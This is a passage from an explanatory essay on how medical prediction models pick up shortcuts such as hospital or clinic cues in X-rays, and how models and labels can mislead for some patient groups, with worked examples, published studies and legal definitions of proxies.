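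A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the two hospitals' images. Another network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from these two. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

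The pneumonia network's score fell in Indiana mainly because the pooled test had exaggerated its ability. That test included many pairs of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and the network could rank those using signs of which hospital each came from. Its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as it had within either hospital. Scoring a model separately within each hospital is a simple way to catch this problem.

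To show that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers created five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
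| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on patients from the hospitals it was trained on but tended to do worse on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is fairly clear.

Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

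### Beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose a task with no medical basis. They trained standard convolutional networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the American collection used in the knee pain study. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

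They traced the networks' success to several confounding variables, which were related to both the image and the patient's diet. The clinic where the patient had the X-ray was probably one of them. A separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), reports that the same type of network, trained to identify the clinical centre from the X-ray, was right more than 95% of the time. The centres' patients also differed in their demographics and outcomes.

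A network can predict who avoids beer better than chance just by recognising the clinic. Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each, and 300 avoid beer at the first and 600 at the second. A network that gives everyone at the second clinic the same higher score than everyone at the first has an AUC of 0.65, even though it can't distinguish between any two patients at the same clinic.

Such cues are difficult to remove. Hill and colleagues report that they could not simply remove or adjust them by pre-processing the images. In *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. He added that a model prevented from learning one cue "will instead learn another it previously ignored", and concluded that using models to discover new medical patterns requires much stronger proof.

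Researchers can test other models the same way, by training their network on an outcome that the image shouldn't predict. If it succeeds, they know that the images contain information indirectly related to that outcome. But that information may not be an artefact. Men tend to have larger knees than women and probably drink more beer, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from real anatomy. Success with beer also doesn't prove that a network trained on pain uses the same information. A failure wouldn't prove much either, because an artefact might be related to pain but not to beer drinking.

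In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) use a more targeted version. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random and changed the sharpness or contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart can only have learned to detect the change, because neither half shows any disease. They applied these detectors to collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If a sharpness detector can separate infected from uninfected patients, the two groups' images must differ in sharpness, and a diagnostic network could exploit that difference. On the popular public collection COVIDx, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three collections compiled by medical professionals, both stayed between 0.45 and 0.56. The method finds only the artefacts that researchers think to build a detector for.

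### Testing on patients from elsewhere

External validation exposed the same problem in COVIDx. A network trained on it scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on a similar number of X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. That network scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the outside collections, so choosing by internal scores alone would have favoured the model that did worse on outside images.

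A model's performance can drop at another hospital even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because patients there may be harder to diagnose or the labels may follow a different standard. X-rays from Mount Sinai, for example, were labelled positive for pneumonia even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

A good external result can also be misleading, as the asthma case suggests. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, and since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, it might pass external validation. But in an emergency department, it would miss patients who had not yet been treated, the ones it is meant to find. External validation is therefore a good test for traces of data collection but a poor one for traces of care, which researchers have to check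 for by testing the model on patients at the stage of care where doctors would use it.

### Covering the relevant anatomy

If a network can still diagnose a lung disease after researchers have covered the lungs, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mask of Truth* on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained separate networks on whole images, on images with the lungs removed, and on images showing only the lungs. Because the outline of a removed lung still reveals its shape, they also made versions with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out.

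Networks trained and tested on images with this rectangle blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A regression using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks had picked up more than these basic facts. A radiology resident looking at a sample of images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease. On whole images from an outside collection, the AUC of the networks trained on blacked-out images fell to 0.58 for effusion and 0.52 for pneumonia, so most of what they had learned was probably specific to PadChest.

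Those networks show that PadChest contains shortcuts, but an ordinary network might not use them when the lungs are visible. Networks trained on whole images were therefore also tested on partly covered ones. They did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible, and for effusion and pneumonia the lungs alone gave results near or below chance. This is worrying but not conclusive, because a lung cut out on a black background looks like nothing in the training data and could cause errors even in a network that normally uses the lungs. The area outside the lungs can also contain real evidence, since the fluid in an effusion collects around them and some of it may remain visible.

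Masking also doesn't remove artefacts inside the relevant anatomy. Blur or a particular scanner's noise affects the lungs as much as the rest of the image, so a network given only the lungs could still use these artefacts.

### Why a heat map over the right region is not enough

A heat map seems to offer an easier check, because researchers can see whether a network "looks at" the knee or at a marker in the corner. One common method, which the knee pain researchers used, measures

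importance of region R = |f(x) − f(x with R covered)|

where f(x) is the network's prediction for image x. As with the mug shots, the result shows how much the prediction depends on region R, but not what the network calculates from the pixels there. If a knee network's map is brightest over the joint, the network may be responding to a narrowed gap or an unknown defect in the bone. It may also be responding to how sharp the image is, since blur shows most clearly at the edges of bones. All of these could produce much the same map.

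Sourget and colleagues found a possible example in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, a hollow inside the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. The masking test gave reassuring results. Networks had an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc and 0.58 without it, and the heat map for the whole-image network highlighted the disc, as a doctor would expect.

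The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. It had apparently learned to treat a larger visible disc as a sign of glaucoma, which would be a particular problem in populations whose discs are naturally larger or smaller. This doesn't prove that the whole-image network also used disc size, but no one could have ruled that out from its heat map.

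Heat maps reveal some shortcuts. In the chest X-rays, they showed that a network used pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. They work best when the artefact is a separate object in an unexpected place. But a plausible map is weak evidence that a network is using a medically meaningful feature. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* points out that the refried beans network also came with heat maps.

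### Editing images

A more direct test is to change one feature in an image and see whether the prediction changes as it should. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that edits real chest X-rays according to text instructions, such as to add a hernia. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six conditions the researchers went on to use, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of the images.

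Cooke and colleagues added one condition at a time to healthy X-rays and gave the edited images to four existing models that each predict many conditions. Every model also raised its estimates for conditions they had not added. Even in the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass moved the patient up by 20 to 58 percentile points in the rankings for the other conditions. They conclude that the models partly rely on how ill a patient looks overall, which would be a useful shortcut in hospital data because sick people often have several conditions.

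They also used the edited images as a remedy, by training a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher in internal tests than that of a model trained on the same real images alone, and 1% to 11% higher in external tests for five of the six conditions. However, the new model tended to underestimate a condition when another was present, because each edited image had only one added condition.

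The edits sometimes change more than the researchers asked for. When they requested a condition other than an enlarged heart, the tool often enlarged the heart too, in 35% to 50% of cases for most conditions and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that then raised its estimate for an enlarged heart was correct to do so.

The tool may also leave less visible traces in the images it edits. It builds on an image generator called RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector distinguished almost perfectly between real X-rays and images that RoentGen had made from scratch. The problem may be smaller for Cooke's team, because their tool edits real X-rays and they found no major change in the overall distribution of brightness. But they compared real images with edited ones, so if editing leaves any trace, some of the rise in unrelated estimates could be a reaction to it. Running a healthy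 X-ray through the tool without adding a condition would help separate the effect of editing from the effect of the added condition.

Researchers also have to choose what to edit, and they can choose a hernia or a pacemaker but not an indicator that nobody has thought of. The morphing method used on mug shots and heart traces avoids this limit by using the network's score to guide the changes. It can reveal unexpected features, but people still have to work out whether those features are artefacts.

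### What this implies for the knee pain study

The knee pain study used the same collection and the same type of network as the beer and beans study. Its network explained only a small part of the variation in pain, and a shortcut could plausibly produce a signal that weak. The most obvious shortcut would be to identify the clinic and predict more pain where patients tended to report more.

The researchers had anticipated this, and their best check was the retraining that left out one clinic at a time. A network trained without a clinic's images can't have learned how much pain that clinic's patients report, yet it predicted their pain only slightly less accurately than a network trained with those images. Some of that small loss could come from having fewer training images. The networks still accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain at the clinics left out, compared with 7% for the grade.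 Recognising individual clinics therefore explains little of the result. The check would miss a cue that several clinics shared, such as the same model of X-ray machine used for similar patients.

They also controlled for suspected confounders with a regression that predicted the pain score from the network's output together with the clinic, the visit, which knee it was, and the patient's age, sex, marital status, body mass index, history of knee surgery or injury, smoking and drinking. Adding these variables lowered the coefficient on the network's output from 0.94 to 0.77, whereas it would have fallen close to zero if the network had merely detected them. In a separate check, the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each of four ranges of body mass index.

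Controlling for confounders can remove real signal. An old injury, for example, may have damaged the joint in a way that the X-ray shows and the patient feels. Controlling for confounders can also leave artefacts in place, because a regression adjusts only for what someone recorded, and only as accurately as they recorded it. Cajas and colleagues combined more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts automatically in one software package, but users still have to name the attributes they suspect. When the researchers tested 12 of the methods on artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of them falsely detected one every time.

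Another result from the pain study is harder to explain as an artefact. Among patients who began with the same level of pain, those whose X-rays the network rated one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The network's output also weakly predicted which knees would later get a worse grade from radiologists. A clinic's contrast settings could produce these predictions only if its patients also got worse faster than patients elsewhere.

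Together, these checks address the worry about clinics fairly well. They are less convincing about the patient's body and way of life, which may affect an X-ray in ways that a few recorded variables don't capture. Putting the beer network through all the checks would test how strict they are. If it also kept most of its accuracy at unfamiliar clinics and after the same controls, passing the checks would mean much less.

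Even if the pain network passed a test on a separate collection of patients, it might be detecting an effect of pain rather than a cause. People who avoid putting weight on a sore leg can lose bone and muscle there, and an X-ray may show the loss. A network that detected this loss would correctly identify patients in pain at any hospital, but treating the thinner bone would not relieve their pain.

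## How an indicator that differs between groups changes predictions

An indicator can be free of artefacts and still predict well in one group of people and badly in another. Goodman, Goel and Cullen (2018), in *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, give the hypothetical example of an algorithm that picks discoloured teeth as a better predictor of lung cancer than patients' own answers about smoking. In some groups the algorithm might be right, presumably because tobacco stains teeth and some smokers don't admit to smoking. But stained teeth don't cause lung cancer, so they may not predict it in groups with different diets or dental care.

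Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two towns smoke, and 12 of those 20 have stained teeth. In one town, 8 of the 80 non-smokers also have stains, so 12 of the 20 people with stains are smokers, or 60%. In the other town, people drink a lot of strong tea, and 40 of the 80 non-smokers have stains. Only 12 of the 52 people with stains there are smokers, or 23%, so a doctor learns almost nothing about whether a patient smokes from their teeth.

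Goodman and colleagues trace the problem to the missing causal link. They contrast the teeth with the inputs of the Framingham model, a long-established formula for heart disease risk, whose developers used prior knowledge to choose causes such as smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. But a model built on causes doesn't always carry over to new groups either. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, note that the Framingham participants came from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts, and that the model's scores can lead doctors to treat people from some ethnic minorities too much or too little. A limp, by contrast, is an effect of knee pain rather than a cause, yet it would be a good sign of knee pain almost anywhere. Knowing why an indicator works helps people guess where it will stop working, but the prediction's accuracy depends on whether the indicator is related to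 the outcome in the same way in each group.

### The average that a model learns

As Recht's derivation showed, the best prediction for a person, if the score is squared error, is the rate of the outcome among everyone with the same record. When those people come from several groups, that rate is a weighted average:

E[Y | x] = Σ P(g | x) × E[Y | x, g]

Y is 1 for someone who is ill and 0 for someone who isn't, so E[Y | x] is the share of people with record x who are ill. The record doesn't include the person's group, g. E[Y | x, g] is the share of people who are ill among members of group g with record x. E[Y | x] is the average of these shares over all the groups, with each group weighted by P(g | x), the share of people with record x who belong to it. A flexible model with plenty of training cases tends towards E[Y | x], and its error for a group is the gap between E[Y | x] and E[Y | x,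 g].

With only two groups, A and B, a little algebra gives the error for B:

E[Y | x] − E[Y | x, B] = P(A | x) × (E[Y | x, A] − E[Y | x, B])

The error for B grows with the difference between the groups and with the share of people with record x who belong to A. If the groups differ by 10 percentage points and 90% of the people with the record are in A, the estimate is off by 9 points for B and by 1 point for A. Paulus and Kent similarly conclude that when models leave out race, their predictions mostly reflect the patients in the majority. Collecting more cases doesn't reduce the error if the mix of groups stays the same. The error shrinks if the group can be inferred from x, as it might be from an X-ray, because P(g | x) is then close to 0 or 1.

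### A model that wins overall and loses in one group

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 800 are in group A and 200 are in group B, and 20% of each group is ill. A model flags everyone with a sign that it has found but nobody has named. This sign appears in 80% of ill people in A, 40% of ill people in B, and 10% of healthy people in each group. A written rule flags everyone with a known sign, which appears in 50% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in each group.

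| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Ill people flagged by the model | 128 | 16 | 144 |
| Ill people flagged by the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy people flagged by the model | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged by the rule | 64 | 16 | 80 |

With the same 80 false alarms, the model finds 144 of the 200 ill people and the rule finds 100. Someone who looked only at these totals would choose the model, even though it finds fewer of the ill people in group B (16 of 40, against 20 for the rule). The model's AUC is also higher than the rule's over everyone (0.81 against 0.70) but lower within group B (0.65 against 0.70).

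The model's probabilities are also wrong for both groups.

| | Model's estimate | True risk in A | True risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the unnamed sign | 64.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| People without it | 7.2% | 5.3% | 14.3% |

Of the 776 people without the sign, 608 are in A and 168 in B. The formula gives them all an estimated risk of 0.783 × 5.26% + 0.217 × 14.29% = 7.2%, which is 2 percentage points too high for people in A and 7 too low for people in B. If a clinic sent home everyone with an estimated risk below 10%, it would send home 24 of the 40 ill people in B, compared with 32 of the 160 ill people in A.

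An overall test of calibration would not reveal any of this. The model gives 224 people a risk of 64.3%, and 144 of them (64.3%) are ill. It gives 776 people a risk of 7.2%, and 56 of them (7.2%) are ill. Among people without the sign, the model predicts about 44 ill people in A and 12 in B, while the true numbers are 32 and 24, so the overestimate in A cancels the underestimate in B.

External validation would not help if the other hospital had the same mix of patients, because the model would again find 72% of the ill people there. If the proportions were reversed, with 800 people in B and 200 in A, the model would find 96 of the 200 ill people and the rule would find 100. The rule would find more ill people overall once B made up more than three-quarters of the patients.

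The problem can persist even if the model also receives the known sign. Suppose that in each group the two signs occur independently among ill people, and also among healthy people. A model given both signs would then estimate a risk of 50% for people with only the unnamed sign and 28% for people with only the known one. With any threshold between those figures, it would flag the same 224 people as before. This order is wrong in group B, where the true risk is 36% for people with only the unnamed sign and 45% for people with only the known one.

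Researchers have overlooked such differences. *The downside of machine learning in health care* (Nadis, 2022) describes how the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi wrote several papers on predicting patients' outcomes and tested her models on all the patients together. Near the end of her doctorate, a member of her committee asked whether she had checked how well the models worked for different groups. When she did, she found that they often worked worse for some groups, including Black women.

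### Different base rates

The risk among people with a sign depends on how common the illness is and on how strongly the sign points to it. Odds, the number of ill people for each healthy one, separate the two:

odds of illness in group g, given the sign = (ill people in g ÷ healthy people in g) × (share of ill people in g with the sign ÷ share of healthy people in g with it)

In the worked example, the base-rate factor is 0.25 in both groups. The factor for the strength of the sign is 8 in A and 4 in B, so the odds are 2 in A and 1 in B, which are risks of 67% and 50%. In other cases the base rates differ too. Using the equation also means assuming that people recorded the sign in the same way in both groups, and that a recorded illness means the same thing in both. Either assumption can fail, so together with differences in base rate and in the strength of the sign, there are four ways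 predictions can go wrong for a group.

Paulus and Kent work through an example in which two groups of 100 people differ only in their base rate of illness, with 20 people ill in the first group and 30 in the second. In both groups, a test flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Among flagged people, 50% are ill in the first group and 63% in the second. Among unflagged people, about 6% are ill in the first group and 10% in the second. A model that pooled the two groups would give every flagged person a risk of 57%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

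The clinic could instead make a flag mean a 50% risk in both groups, but it would then have to flag about 39% of the healthy people in the group with more illness, compared with 20% in the other group. Unless a test is perfect, it can't have both the same error rates and the same calibration in two groups with different base rates.

This result helps explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 an investigation using data on more than 7,000 arrests reported that, even among people who did not reoffend, the program gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white ones. Its developers replied that the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Neither claim shows whether those rates are accurate. If police arrest one group more readily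 for the same behaviour, some of the difference in recorded rates comes from using arrests to measure reoffending.

### A different link between sign and outcome

Stained teeth and the unnamed sign in the worked example both predict more strongly in some groups than in others. Genetic risk scores are a real example of this problem. According to Paulus and Kent, scores derived mainly from people of European descent generally perform very poorly in other populations. One reason is that many of the genetic markers in these scores don't cause disease themselves. They lie close to a variant that does, and people in one population tend to inherit the two together. In another population the two may occur together less often, so the marker predicts disease less well.

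The same indicator can predict opposite outcomes in different groups. Low body weight may go with good health in young adults and with serious illness in frail elderly people. If the opposite effects are about equally strong and the groups are about the same size, the average E[Y | x] hardly changes with weight. A model that can't distinguish the groups would then ignore body weight, even though it is a useful indicator in both.

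### Different recording of the sign

The underlying fact may matter equally in both groups but be recorded better in one. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this with family history of colorectal cancer, a known risk factor for the disease. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from twelve states in the southeastern United States, about 69% Black and the rest White. None had colorectal cancer at the start, and about 1.4% developed it over the next ten years.

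Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more said they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Zink and colleagues take this as a sign that Black participants' answers were less reliable, which fits earlier studies of family history in medical records.

The researchers then measured how well the answer predicted cancer, taking age into account. Among White participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of getting the cancer. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so the answer had almost no predictive value. A model that did not use race estimated a ratio of 1.26 for everyone, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. Its overall risk estimates were also too low for Black participants and too high for White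 participants. Adding race to the model improved the estimates for both groups.

Family history probably explains only a small part of that miscalibration, because fewer than 7% of participants reported one. Among the rest, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants, after adjustment for the other inputs. Most of the miscalibration therefore seems to reflect a difference in base rates, which the researchers attribute to several factors, including unequal screening and access to care.

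Underreporting also seems too weak to explain the whole fall from 1.74 to 0.98. If a family history really multiplies the risk by 1.74, and twice as many Black participants have one as report it, the people recorded as having no family history would include a few who do. Their average risk would be about 5% higher than that of people who truly have none, and the ratio would fall only to about 1.66. False reports would lower the ratio more. If half the people who reported a family history were mistaken, perhaps because the relative had a different cancer, it would drop to about 1.4. People who know about a relative's cancer may also differ from others in ways that affect their own risk. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded the answers differently and when they also controlled for education, income and insurance, but they accept that other statistical effects may contribute.

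In the data, the recorded answer predicted cancer in one group but not in the other. The data can't directly show how much of this comes from bad records and how much from a real difference in how family history relates to cancer risk. The cause doesn't affect how a model uses the existing records, but it matters to a hospital that wants better predictions, because asking patients more carefully about their relatives will help only if the records are at fault.

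An instrument can cause the same problem even when no answers are missing. Nadis reports that manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. The devices are inaccurate for people with darker skin, especially when their oxygen is low. If two patients have the same reading but one patient's reading is too high, a model that relies on those readings will miss that this patient has less oxygen.

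### A label that means different things

The outcome in the records may also represent something different in each group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such programs cover about 200 million people a year. The program uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

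The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. As a predictor of cost, the program was well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia.

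The scores differed from patients' needs because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

In the notation used above, the program estimated E[C | x], where C is cost, but the hospital wanted E[H | x], where H is the patient's need for care. Suppose one group receives $2,000 of care per condition and another receives $1,600. A patient with four conditions in the first group costs $8,000, and so does a patient with five conditions in the second. A perfect predictor of cost would give both patients the same score. Adding each patient's group as an input would only help it predict the lower spending.

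How much a better label would help depends on the comparison. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it used patients' actual health, which no program would know in advance. When the researchers trained new models on the same kind of claims data, the top 3% was 14.1% Black if the label was cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. That improvement is large, though much smaller than the one in the simulation. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from a health care foundation, reports that including predicted chronic illnesses in the original program reduced its racial bias by 84%.

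The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions from the same score ranges would have raised it to 26.9%.

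Bias in a label is harder to detect than differences in base rates, signs or recording. In the worked example, a clinic could find the problem by comparing estimates with outcomes in each group separately. If it used costs as the outcome, the same comparison would show nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues similarly that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure. Paulus and Kent point out that people can recognise this kind of bias only if they know something about how the data were produced. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with diagnoses and laboratory results. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool, AEquity, that used data from 1,024 patients in this case to pick the least biased of three possible labels. But such a tool can choose only among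 labels that somebody has collected.

Sometimes the same flaw in the data affects both the indicator and the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are not relevant to strokes, but they all show that a patient uses health care heavily. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer cases of sinusitis on record, and perhaps fewer mild strokes too. Such a model could look accurate even for these people, because the strokes it failed to predict would also be missing from the test data.

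A model's ability to find unlisted indicators becomes a drawback when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health-cost case to examine how the choice of inputs matters. Suppose a developer adds each patient's distance from the nearest clinic. If people who live far away receive less care, this input improves the prediction of cost but lowers the scores of distant patients who are just as ill as those nearby. A developer who lists the inputs can notice this one and leave it out, but a model that takes in thousands of billing codes, or the full text of doctors' notes, may find dozens of similar indicators of poor access without anyone knowing, and each will improve its accuracy on test data.

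Decisions based on a biased label can also make the bias worse. Paulus and Kent give the example of models that predict death in intensive care, which doctors might use to decide that further treatment is futile. If some groups of patients mostly go to hospitals with worse or less aggressive care, more of them die, and the model predicts a higher risk of death for similar patients. Doctors may then stop treating those patients earlier, which adds more deaths to the next set of training data. This is the reverse of the asthma case, where good care made sick patients look safe. Goodman and colleagues discuss a similar use of predictions in cancer. Withdrawing treatment from a group with poor survival might be appropriate if their tumours resist it, but would be unfair if they had died sooner because doctors used to treat them badly, and doctors can't tell which is true from the survival figures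 alone.

### Written rules and indicators without names

One objection is that written rules have the same fault. A checklist gives the same answer to everyone with the same signs, regardless of group. If its estimates come only from people outside group B, the error for B is the whole difference between the groups.

The objection is correct, and the knee grading scale is an example. Kellgren had studied rheumatism in miners at a coal mine in North West England before he and Lawrence published the scale. Kohn and colleagues report that Kellgren and Lawrence tested how consistently readers could apply it on 510 X-rays of eight different joints, taken from 85 people aged 55 to 64 in an urban population. An influential American study later applied the scale to 1,424 elderly people in Framingham, none of them Black or Hispanic. Some insurers now require the grade before they will approve a knee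 replacement. Yet in the knee study, the grade accounted for far less of the racial gap in pain than the network did, although nobody could name the network's indicators.

Naming an indicator still matters, because people can criticise and change a written sign. Researchers have criticised the knee scale for assuming that spurs always appear before the joint narrows, and for ignoring arthritis behind the kneecap. They have also reworded Grade 2 more than once, and one team had readers grade the knees of 3,071 people with five versions of the scale to see which gave consistent results. The knee network's developers can't reword the pattern it responds to, so they can only retrain it and see whether the results improve.

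Being able to name a sign also helps people work out which groups it might mislead them about. If the sign is stained teeth, a dentist could warn doctors, before any patient has had a scan, that it will mislead them in a town of tea drinkers. If nobody can name the sign, people have to wait for outcomes and compare them by group, which they can do only for groups that appear in the records. A hospital usually records age and sex, but probably not how much tea its patients drink. If the sign's meaning depended on tea, the hospital could compare outcomes by age and sex and still miss the problem.

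Even when the hospital records the right group, it may have too few cases to estimate the model's detection rate precisely. In the worked example, the model flags 16 of the 40 ill people in B, or 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The hospital could be confident that the model does worse in B than in A, where it flags 80%, but this rate alone would not show whether it does worse than the rule, which flags 50%. If B had 50 members instead of 200, the model would flag 4 of 10 ill people, and the plausible range would be about 17% to 69%.

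Knowing which indicator raised a score also helps in individual cases. A doctor who knows that stained teeth raised a patient's score can ask whether the patient drinks tea, and disregard the score if so. Tea drinking is then a version of Meehl's broken leg, a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A doctor who sees only the score has no reason to ask about tea, and can't tell whether it matters if the patient mentions it.

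These advantages help only if someone uses them. As soon as the knee scale appeared, anyone could have asked whether its signs suited other groups of patients, but it came into wide use anyway. In one respect, a model is easier to check than a rule like this. Once a hospital has X-rays and pain scores from a new group of patients, it can run the network on all the X-rays in a few hours, whereas checking the scale would mean paying radiologists to grade every image.

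## When a model can infer group membership

Leaving race out of a hospital model's inputs may do little to make the model treat racial groups alike. The program that underestimated Black patients' need for extra care did not use race, and a model's other inputs can together reveal someone's group even if each is almost useless alone.

### Many weak clues

Suppose half of a clinic's patients belong to group A and half to group B. The clinic's records contain many yes-or-no facts, each true of 55% of people in A and 45% of people in B, and unrelated to one another within each group. A guess based on a single fact will be right 55% of the time. But each "yes" multiplies the odds that the patient is in A by 0.55/0.45, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. A patient with 60 yeses and 40 noes has 20 more yeses than noes, so the odds are (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. Most patients' records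 are less lopsided, but a guess based on 100 facts will still be right 84% of the time, and a guess based on 400 facts 98% of the time.

Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the deleted variable is still present in another form. The calculation depends on the facts being unrelated within each group. If every pair of facts were correlated at just 0.1, perhaps because several of them tend to be true of poorer patients, 100 facts would identify the right group only about 62% of the time, and adding more would hardly help.

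Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested how well models could predict race or ethnicity from the records of 5.2 million American primary care patients who had stated theirs. They first trained a model on patients' names and neighbourhoods. Adding more than 1,000 other variables, including insurance, allergies, blood pressure, diagnoses and procedures, raised the AUC only from 0.893 to 0.907, averaged so that every racial group counted equally. Models trained on all the other variables without names or neighbourhoods never did as well as the model trained only on names and neighbourhoods.

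This is good evidence against the claim that a large enough dataset will reveal race almost perfectly. But it doesn't show that medical records contain little information about race, since diagnoses may overlap with information already in the name and address. Cheng and colleagues cite another study in which a network had an AUC of 0.83 using demographic facts and diagnosis codes. Group membership can also affect a model's predictions even when it can't be inferred with certainty.

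It is also hard to guess which variables to remove. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Boston mortgage data in which ordinary credit information predicted race better than ZIP codes did, although ZIP codes are the standard example of a stand-in for race.

### What makes an indicator a proxy

All of these clues are proxies for race in the loose sense that they correlate with it. A law against using race can't sensibly ban everything that does, so lawyers and philosophers have looked for a narrower definition of a proxy. Hellman (2025) sorts their definitions into three groups in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*.

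The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as an indicator that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with a protected trait. Under historical definitions, an indicator is a proxy if past discrimination or injustice explains its connection with the trait. The test under US constitutional law is whether somebody chose the indicator because of that connection. The Supreme Court applied this test in 1979 to a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The law would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had passed it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

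Hellman uses two cases to show that the accounts conflict. In one, an insurer barred from using genetic information relies instead on membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a bank's algorithm uses ZIP codes to predict who will repay a loan, without anyone intending to exclude Black and Latino borrowers.

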